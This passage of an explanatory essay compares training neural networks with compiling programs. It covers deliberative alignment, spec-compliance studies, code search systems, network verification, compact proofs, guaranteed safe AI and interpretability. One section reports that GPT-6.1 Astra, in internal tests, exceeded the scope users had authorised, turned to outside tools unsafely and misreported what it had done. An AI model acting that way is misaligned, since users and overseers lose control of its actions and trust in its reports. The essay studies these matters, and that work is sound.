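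Developers have no procedure that ensures the text determines the model's behaviour, as "compiles to" suggests it does. In 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, one of the more direct methods for training a model to follow written rules. A model first receives a user's request and the relevant part of the specification, and writes out its reasoning about how the rules apply before it answers. Another model, also given the rules, discards poor examples. OpenAI then fine-tunes the model on the remaining reasoning and answers with the rules removed from the prompt, so that the model learns to recall and apply them itself. Reinforcement learning follows, in which a model given the rules scores new answers.

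Deliberative alignment resembles Compile by Training on a larger scale. A model reads the text and writes examples of following it, and gradient descent fits the weights to those examples. The developer's meaning can get lost in the same places as in the arXiv example: the rules may be unclear, the model that applies them or scores responses against them may misread them, the training requests may leave out important cases, and the trained model may not fit the examples exactly. Unlike the small adapter for extracting identifiers, the trained model can reason about the rules when it meets a new case, but only using the version of them it has learned.

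### Measuring whether models follow their documents

Ahmed and colleagues tested how well models follow their own developers' documents. They split each document into individual statements and had GPT-4.1 write 20 prompts to test each one. A model from the same developer then answered the prompts and judged whether its own answers complied. Anthropic scored 81.6%, OpenAI 75.9% and Google 64%. The researchers chose prompts to produce a mixture of compliant and non-compliant answers, so these figures don't measure how often ordinary users would see a violation. Google's score is also hard to interpret because its document was a 2022 list of rules for an earlier chatbot, Sparrow, and Google may never have trained the Gemini models in the test to follow it.

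In at least one case, a low score reflected a problem with the text. Under OpenAI's specification, the assistant should try to prevent imminent harm, but it should also avoid advice that could cause immediate injury if someone followed it badly, and give a disclaimer and general precautions instead. Several models responded to an emergency by explaining how to perform CPR, and the judges marked their answers as violations. Ahmed and colleagues think the judges applied the narrow wording and missed the point of the rule. If OpenAI used a similar judge to reward a model during training, the model might learn to follow the text accurately and withhold instructions that could save someone's life, which the specification's writers would not want.

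A rule about refusals gives a clearer sign that a developer's preferences reached its models. Under the specification, refusals should be about a sentence long, with a brief apology and no preaching. OpenAI's models mostly followed this rule, while most others did poorly. Overall, Anthropic's models followed OpenAI's specification better than OpenAI's own models did, but their refusals were often long and included remarks that sounded judgemental. The short refusals probably come from OpenAI's training, though OpenAI may have written the rule to describe a habit its models already had.

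To measure how much a text influences a model, researchers need to know how well the model would have followed it anyway. Rhodes and Singer (2026) measured this baseline in *BMMS*. They extracted rules from OpenAI's Model Spec and from Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's equivalent, and tested each rule with a direct request, a scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to pressure the model into breaking it. They ran the tests for both documents on models from both companies and on three models from developers who had written neither.

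Rhodes and Singer looked separately at hard constraints, which are rules stated with words like "must". When each model was tested on its own developer's document, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke these rules in none of 88 tests, Claude Sonnet in 3 of 87, and GPT-4o in 58 of 160, or 36.2%. The GPT-4o version was 16 months older than the Model Spec version, so OpenAI can't have trained it on that exact text. They therefore tested the newer GPT-5.5 as well, using only the direct requests and the attempts at pressure. In these tests, GPT-5.5 broke the Model Spec's hard constraints 31.7% of the time and GPT-4o 41.5%. The two Claude models, which OpenAI's document was never meant for, broke them 22.0% and 23.2% of the time.

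Anthropic's models therefore followed OpenAI's hard constraints better than OpenAI's own models did, so it is hard to treat a high score as evidence that a developer has trained its text into the weights. Many of the rules require things that any developer would want, such as honesty, and a model can learn these without being trained on the document.

Rhodes and Singer also estimated how much better each model did on its own developer's document than on the other one, after adjusting for difficulty. Every model did better on Claude's Constitution, including those with no connection to either company. Relative to the average of the three outside models, Haiku's advantage on its own document was 3.8 points out of 100, Sonnet's was 2.5 and GPT-4o's was −2.7. None of these figures is clearly different from zero. The documents may still have influenced the models, since the experiment can't detect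 influence on rules that both documents share, and the three outside models differed from one another by more than the effect being measured. But a compiled program should match its own source far better than someone else's, and these models showed no clear sign of that.

The phrasing of a request also affects compliance. GPT-4o's overall compliance score was 21.3 points lower when users tried to pressure it than when they asked directly, while the scores of the two Claude models hardly changed. If a compiler translated a rule correctly, the program would apply it however the user worded the request.

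Some uncertainty comes from the tests themselves. When Rhodes and Singer had three models judge the same answers, GPT-4o's rate of hard-constraint violations ranged from 22.5% to 42.5% depending on the judge, although the ranking of the tested models barely changed. They also found that splitting a document into separate rules tends to remove qualifications, so a model could fail a test for doing something the full text allows. This inflates the number of violations, and it shows that even the researchers' own pipeline lost some of the text's meaning.

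### A capable model that exceeded its instructions

Newer models don't necessarily follow instructions more faithfully. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in internal tests, the model tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. In some tests, it also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

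According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, GPT-6.1 Astra had also become better at finishing complex tasks instead of stopping early. But it could turn to outside tools or services when this was unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

"Finish the task" and "stay within what the user authorised" are easy to state, and they conflict only in some situations. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a website, and the agent finds that it needs a password nobody gave it. A person would know to ask. A programmer could write a check that blocks access until the user agrees, and a correct compiler would preserve that check in every situation. Training has to establish the same priority through examples and rewards, and training a model to persist can weaken it. OpenAI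 said it would investigate why its model had become worse at staying within what users authorised, so even the developers couldn't immediately trace the behaviour to a particular instruction or reward.

### Whether English has a meaning to preserve

A defender of the analogy can object that these comparisons are unfair. Leroy's theorem depends on a formal semantics for C, and English has none. Nobody has defined "urgent" for every possible email, so no translation could preserve the definition. Partial fidelity may be the most people can expect when they use words like this.

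The objection is right about many individual cases. Two sensible people can disagree about whether an email that asks for a reply by Thursday is urgent, and a network that gives either answer hasn't mistranslated anything. Courts and employers also rely on texts that don't settle every case in advance. In the CPR example, the best remedy is probably to rewrite the rule, much as LLVM's developers did when they found that their manual could be read in several ways.

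But vagueness accounts for only some of the errors. The description of the arXiv function clearly rules out returning an identifier from an /abs/ link. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, annotators judged 98 of the 100 descriptions unambiguous, and their answers matched the reference 92 times. The compiled networks matched 57.20% of the answers on the full test set, and 73.78% after the researchers removed the examples on which two strong models disagreed. The annotators had the same descriptions and inputs as the system, so most of the gap between their results and the networks' must come from the translation rather than the English.

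A fairer standard for English would resemble Alive2's rule for compilers, which lets a translation do anything where the original leaves the result undefined. The network would have to do whatever competent readers agree the text requires, and where they disagree, it could do anything that at least one of them would accept. This standard would allow for the vagueness of "urgent" but would still fail a network that returns identifiers from the wrong links. Alive2 can search for a counterexample because it has a formula for what the original function does. Nobody has a formula for what competent readers would agree on, so people have to choose some inputs, ask readers or a model to judge each result, and estimate how the network does on the rest.

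## Checking the finished network against a specification

People can only estimate how well a trained network follows an English description. They can prove some ordinary programs correct, even without knowing how those programs were produced. Researchers have done this for programs they found by random search. Gradient descent is also a kind of search, so these results help show whether search is the reason trained networks lack a compiler's guarantee.

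### Random edits and a proof

Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, describe STOKE, a system that looks for the fastest version of a short piece of machine code. It starts with code that a compiler produced and repeatedly makes a random edit. It might replace an instruction, change the register that an instruction uses, or swap two instructions. After each edit it calculates a cost:

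cost = errors on test inputs + estimated running time

STOKE counts errors by running the original and the edited code on 32 test inputs and comparing the results bit by bit. If the original leaves 1111 in a register and the edited code leaves 1101, the penalty rises by 1. STOKE keeps every edit that lowers the penalty. It also keeps some that raise it, because otherwise the search would easily get stuck.

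So far this resembles training a network, since STOKE makes small changes to lower a score on sample inputs. But when a piece of code passes all the tests, a theorem prover compares it with the original, much as Alive2's solver does. If the prover finds an input on which the two differ, that input becomes a new test and the search continues. If it shows there is no such input, the new code is equivalent to the original. STOKE saves the proof for last because each second the researchers could run nearly 500,000 tests but fewer than 100 proofs.

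Schkufza and colleagues' main example is a multiplication routine from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. STOKE started from 116 lines of unoptimised code and found a version with 11 instructions. This version was 16 lines shorter than GCC's best, ran 1.6 times as fast, and was slightly faster than an expert's handwritten code. GCC had split one large multiplication into four smaller ones, whereas STOKE found a processor instruction that does the large multiplication in one step. They point out that no series of small, meaning-preserving edits leads from GCC's version to STOKE's, so a compiler that works through such edits would not have found it.

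One of STOKE's failures shows why the proof matters. The task was to round a number up to the next power of two, such as 5 to 8. A power of two has a single 1 in binary, so a program that always returns zero gets only one bit wrong per test. The cost function gives this useless program a nearly perfect score, and STOKE never found a correct one when it started from random instructions. The theorem prover would reject the program that returns zero, but someone might well deploy a network with such a low loss.

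STOKE works only on code without loops. To keep the proofs fast, it also assumes that programs refer to the stack in a particular simple way. Within these limits, people can rely on the result without trusting the search.

### Sorting routines from a learned search

AlphaDev, a system from DeepMind, replaces the random edits with a trained neural network. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) treat writing assembly code as a game in which the player adds one instruction per turn. The reward depends on whether the program gives the right results on test inputs and on how short or fast it is. The network learns from earlier games which instructions are worth trying. AlphaDev examined at most 12 million programs for a task, while a version that used STOKE's kind of search examined up to 31 trillion.

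AlphaDev found a way to sort three numbers with 17 instructions, where the best human version needed 18. For four numbers it matched the human version's 28, and for five it needed 42 instead of 46. It saved one instruction by leaving out an unnecessary part of a calculation. The human version worked out the smallest of three numbers, *A*, *B* and *C*. But an earlier step had already ensured that *B* was no larger than *C*, so the smaller of *A* and *B* was always the right answer.

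The linked-list shortcut in *Adaptive Neural Compilation* relied on a property that the training data happened to have, whereas AlphaDev's shortcut relies on a condition that the program itself has just established.

AlphaDev's sorting routines only compare numbers and move them around, so only the order of the inputs matters. There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose three 32-bit numbers, but they can come in only 13 different orders, counting ties, so AlphaDev could test every order. For six numbers there are 4,683 orders. In their supplement, Mankowitz and colleagues prove that for routines with a fixed number of inputs, testing every sequence of 0s and 1s is enough, which takes only 64 tests for six numbers.

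Suppose a routine sorts six numbers only by comparing pairs and swapping those in the wrong order, and it mistakenly puts a 5 before a 3. If we replace every input of 5 or more with 1 and every smaller input with 0, the routine will move these as it moved the original numbers, so it will put a 1 before a 0. Any mistake on ordinary numbers therefore shows up in at least one sequence of 0s and 1s, so a routine that sorts all 64 such sequences correctly is correct for every input.

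The researchers rewrote the routines for sorting three, four and five numbers in C++ and submitted them for review, and they are now part of LLVM's standard C++ library. The new routines made sorting up to 70% faster for sequences of five numbers and about 1.7% faster for sequences of more than 250,000. Programs that use the library don't run AlphaDev's network, so anything else the network might do can't affect them.

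Mankowitz and colleagues also used AlphaDev on a routine that decodes numbers in a format Google uses to store and send data. The new version was about three times as fast as the human-written one, but they checked it on only 80 inputs that covered common uses. The same kind of search produced the sorting routines, and the evidence for those is much stronger only because the researchers could test every relevant case.

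STOKE and AlphaDev both search, and people can trust their best results as much as a translation that has passed Alive2's checks, so search can't be what separates training from compiling.

### What a similar check on a network would need

STOKE could prove its results because the original code defined the right result for every input and was short enough for the theorem prover to handle. A similar check on a trained network would need a formal specification of what the network should do and a proof method that works with millions or billions of weights.

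Some networks, such as surrogates and networks that add numbers, have a specification. But nobody can define a stop sign in terms of pixel brightness, so a theorem prover can't check whether a network recognises every stop sign.

Researchers who verify image classifiers usually prove something more limited, called local robustness. They take one image *x* with a known label and choose a small number *ε*. The network is robust at *x* if it gives the same label to every image *x*′ that satisfies

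|*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every pixel *i*

The label must stay the same as long as no pixel changes by more than *ε*. Even a tiny *ε* allows far too many images to test one at a time.

### How bounds pass through the layers

Most verifiers calculate the largest and smallest values each number in the network could take, working layer by layer from the inputs. Suppose a very small network recognises a stop sign from the image's brightness, *x*, which ranges from 0 to 1. One unit calculates *x* + 1 and another calculates *x*, and both would replace a negative result with zero. The network subtracts the second result from the first and outputs "stop sign" if the difference is positive.

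The first unit's value must lie between 1 and 2, and the second's between 0 and 1. The smallest difference these ranges allow is 1 − 1 = 0, so the verifier can't show that the answer is always "stop sign". The actual difference is 1 for every *x*. The bound is too low because it combines the first unit's value for *x* = 0 with the second unit's value for *x* = 1, and no image has both values of *x*.

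One remedy is to split the range of *x* in two. If *x* is between 0 and 0.5, the first unit is at least 1 and the second is at most 0.5, so the difference is at least 0.5. If *x* is between 0.5 and 1, the first unit is at least 1.5 and the second is at most 1, so the difference is again at least 0.5. The verifier has now proved the property for every brightness without running the network on any image.

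Another remedy is to pass formulas through the layers instead of ranges. The verifier then subtracts *x* from *x* + 1 and gets exactly 1. This is harder when a unit's sum might be either negative or positive, because the unit replaces negative sums with zero, which puts a bend in its graph. The verifier can enclose the bend between two straight lines. If the sum *z* could be anywhere from −1 to 3, the unit's output is at most 0.75*z* + 0.75 and at least *αz*, for any *α* between 0 and 1. Some verifiers use gradient methods to find the *α* that gives the tightest bound. Every allowed *α* gives a true bound, so a poor choice only makes the proof less likely to succeed.

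Large networks need many such enclosures, and each one adds some slack. Verifiers reduce the slack by treating a unit as two cases, one where its sum is negative and one where it isn't, because the unit's graph is straight in each. But *n* units can require up to 2ⁿ cases. Dividing the input ranges instead is no easier when there are many inputs. Halving every range for a small colour image with 3,072 numbers would give 2³⁰⁷² separate problems.

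### What the verification competitions reach

Developers of these tools compare them in an annual competition. The 2025 edition had 8 teams and 25 sets of problems, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools and 30 sets, with 3,618 problems in all. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. The networks vary greatly in size:

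| Network's task | Weights | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| Classifying images with a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Classifying images in 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Classifying large images (VGGNet16) | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The competition can include a network even if the tools can't prove much about it. VGGNet16 had only 18 problems, with a total time limit of six hours. Architecture and size both affect what the tools can prove. The transformers in the table are tiny, and even the small interpreter in *Program-as-Weights* is nearly 8,000 times as large.

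Verifiers can be wrong. The competition gave a tool 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for an incorrect one. If a tool reports a counterexample, the organisers can run the network on it and see whether the label changes. A reported proof is harder to check because the organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance, though another tool may refute it by finding a valid counterexample. The developer of one entry acknowledged that it sometimes reports a proof based on samples, which are strong evidence but don't rule out an exception. A language model wrote most of the second-place tool over two months, and nobody has proved that tool correct as Leroy did for CompCert.

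Rounding is another difficulty, because many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while a real network rounds at every step. Ladner and colleagues report that rounding can change the verdict on an input very close to the boundary between two labels. They standardized the software that runs the networks so that everyone would at least get the same verdict.

Within these limits, a proof of robustness guarantees how the network behaves on inputs that nobody has tried, which held-out testing can't do. But each proof covers only images very close to the original. Proofs for 200 photographs cover 200 small regions, and a photograph of the same stop sign in heavy snow would lie outside all of them. The proof also relies on a person to label the original image. For a customer's new, unlabeled photograph, a verifier might show that the network's answer is stable, but not that it is correct.

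The collision-avoidance networks come closer to having a real specification. They have only five inputs, so engineers can write properties that cover whole ranges of situations. The competition's new format can also express properties that involve two networks. In principle, an engineer who has compressed a network could use a verifier to check whether the small version always matches the large one. This would be translation validation for networks, but a small network that passed would also share any mistakes in the large one.

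### Proofs that use an explanation

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove something about a network's behaviour on all its inputs. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a different random seed, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. The task has an exact specification and only 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, so the researchers could test them all. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs and gave about 13,000 wrong answers each.

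Trying every input soon becomes impossible as tasks get larger, so the researchers wanted a shorter proof. They used mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a network's algorithm from its weights. In the simple algorithm they found, the attention layer gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, and the network then copies whichever number received the most attention.

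Because attention takes a weighted average, the researchers could avoid checking every input. They could show that the network handles 5, 9, 2, 7 by checking only simpler sequences that contain the largest number (9), the last number (7) and at most one other number from the original. The number of such sequences grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power. The proof guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 95.31% and took about 2²⁵ arithmetic operations, roughly four million times fewer than trying every input.

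Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees. One that used more of the explanation needed about 2²¹ operations but guaranteed only 70.2% accuracy. Combining two of its estimates less carefully lowered the guarantee to 34.9%. Some other versions guaranteed practically nothing. All of these proofs were about the same networks, which were right almost every time.

The guarantees fell because the explanation left out part of each network. The weights contain the numbers that carry out the algorithm, but also many small irregularities that look like noise. A proof has to allow for the most damage that any unexplained part could do. Suppose the right answer leads by 10 points, and 20 unexplained parts of the network can each change the lead by up to 1 point. In practice these changes would mostly cancel out, but if nobody can say why, the proof has to allow for a loss of 20 points, which would make the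 answer wrong. Gross and colleagues found that these worst-case errors grow quickly from one part of the network to the next. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why the noise stays harmless.

The method also gives researchers a way to judge their explanations. In the general version, described in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a program takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a worst-case bound on the network's performance. A more faithful explanation should lead to a better bound for the same amount of calculation, and Gross and colleagues found signs of this in their own networks.

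These were very small networks with a single layer, and even the best short proof covered only average accuracy. A guarantee of 95.31% allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers and doesn't identify them, so it isn't much help with a rare input that an attacker might look for.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Gross and colleagues were partly motivated by a larger plan called guaranteed safe AI, which David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed in 2024. The plan has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

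For example, an AI system might control the heating of a chemical tank. The world model would be a set of equations relating heating power to temperature, and the specification might be that the temperature must never exceed 200 degrees. Unlike an ordinary dataset, this rule would cover every situation that the equations describe.

However, the proof applies to the real tank only if the equations describe it accurately. If a valve leaks and the world model doesn't include leaks, the tank could overheat without contradicting the theorem. Leroy had a similar worry about whether his formal definition of C was right, but people designed C and wrote it down. Nobody has comparable equations for how a person will act on medical advice or how a market will respond to a new product. The specification is just as hard to write outside engineering. "Never exceed 200 degrees" is a formula, but "never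 mislead the user" depends on the same judgements that made written descriptions hard to turn into weights.

Supporters can answer that the AI system needn't be verified. It could propose a plan or write a program, along with a proof that the result is safe, and a small, trusted checker would accept or reject the proof. The size of the network wouldn't matter, just as people can use AlphaDev's sorting routines without knowing anything about AlphaDev. This is probably the most practical part of their plan, and it already works for small optimisations in LLVM, where Trivet uses a language model to write proofs that Lean checks. But it covers only the outputs that pass through the checker, which leaves out answers with no theorem to prove, such as a language model's advice on whether to take a job.

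### Interpretability as decompilation

Researchers can try to recover a readable program from the weights instead of looking for a specification first. In 2022, Chris Olah compared this with reverse engineering a compiled binary. He likened the weights to the binary, the architecture to the processor that runs it, and the activations to the program's memory. Activations are the intermediate numbers that a network calculates for a particular input.

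A single activation usually has no clear meaning. Steele explains in *Reading Made-Up Minds* that a network represents far more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units and uses each unit for many concepts. Researchers can often separate these overlapping patterns into interpretable features, as OpenAI's researchers did when they found the "toxic persona". To test their understanding of a feature, researchers change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. When researchers strengthened one feature in a version of Claude, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

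Researchers have also found larger pieces of programs. Steele mentions the induction head, in which two attention components together find an earlier copy of the current pattern and continue it. He also describes attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another as a model produces an answer. These graphs have shown a model choosing a rhyme several words before the end of the line and combining intermediate facts to answer a factual question.

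Given the sentences "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red", a capable model can report both Anna's belief and the truth. Steele located a small part of the model's activity that selects which of the two a question is about. By changing only this part, he could switch the model's answer between the believed colour and the real one without changing the stored colours. In an ordinary program, two variables would hold the colours and an `if` statement would choose between them. Critics had long argued that neural networks lack this sort of machinery.

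These results give some support to the view that networks contain programs. But an engineer who decompiles a binary usually recovers the whole program, though in a clumsy form, while researchers have recovered only fragments of large networks.

### The comparison with Deep Blue

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that Deep Blue's builders knew what each number in it meant. They write that all interpretability work so far has achieved less than a thousandth of that understanding, though they admit that they didn't calculate this figure. They also guess that the field is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the way to where it would need to be. Both estimates are based on evidence from about the beginning of 2025.

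Their best example of progress is a demonstration by the research lab Transluce. At the time, language models often answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. The researchers looked at which activations were strongest when a small version of Llama, Meta's language model, made this mistake. Some were associated with dates, the attacks of 11 September and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed these activations, the model gave the right answer.

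Yudkowsky says he applauded because he had never seen anyone find a faulty influence inside a language model and remove it. He also points out that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program. Knowing roughly what millions of activations are related to does not tell us exactly what any one of them means.

Deep Blue is a demanding standard, since few programmers could explain every number in a large modern program. But they can usually find out how the program works when they need to. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which people can understand a system: the task it performs, the algorithm it uses to perform the task, and the physical machinery that carries it out. Developers of a trained network know the task because they chose it, and they know the arithmetic exactly, but they mostly don't know the algorithm.

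Someone who knows that a program plays chess and can read every instruction in its binary still may not know how to beat it. Knowing that the program looks only three moves ahead would help a great deal, because it would miss a threat that takes four moves. If people wrote the program, they chose this limit and can look it up in the source. The developers of a trained network supplied games and a loss, which don't specify how far ahead to look, or whether to look ahead at all, so someone has to discover this from the finished network.

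Engineers know how a single artificial neuron works, but this does not mean they understand the whole network, just as a programmer can know what every processor instruction does and still know nothing about a particular program.

### What a decompiler would leave undone

Suppose interpretability succeeded completely, and researchers could turn any network into readable code. For a network that adds numbers, they could compare the code with the definition of addition and prove it right or wrong. For a network that picks out urgent emails, they might find the rule "urgent if the message mentions a time today and comes from a colleague". The rule would show what the network does with every message, but the people who wanted the network would still have to decide whether it is a good rule.

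Readable code would still be valuable. The email network's developers could notice that their rule ignores urgent messages from customers, even if no test had included one. The code would give them a rule for new inputs that they could check, which a dataset never did. If they corrected the rule and then ran the code itself, a compiler would preserve the corrected rule, and they would no longer need the network.

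Language models have already translated a Breakout network into Python programs on a very small scale, and the programs chose the same move as the network in every position tested. But someone had put a simple rule into that network, and a network that recognises handwriting may not contain one. Lillicrap and Kording estimate that image classifiers need around 100,000 adjustable numbers, which suggests that a faithful translation could run to thousands of pages and that few people would be able to check it.

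A partial translation can help developers find and repair particular faults, as it did in the Transluce demonstration, but it can't show that no others remain. A back door like the one Thompson added to his compiler could be in a part of the network that nobody has explained, and anyone writing a proof would have to assume the worst about that part. In the networks that Gross and colleagues studied, the unexplained part was small and harmless, but it still reduced some of their guarantees almost to zero.
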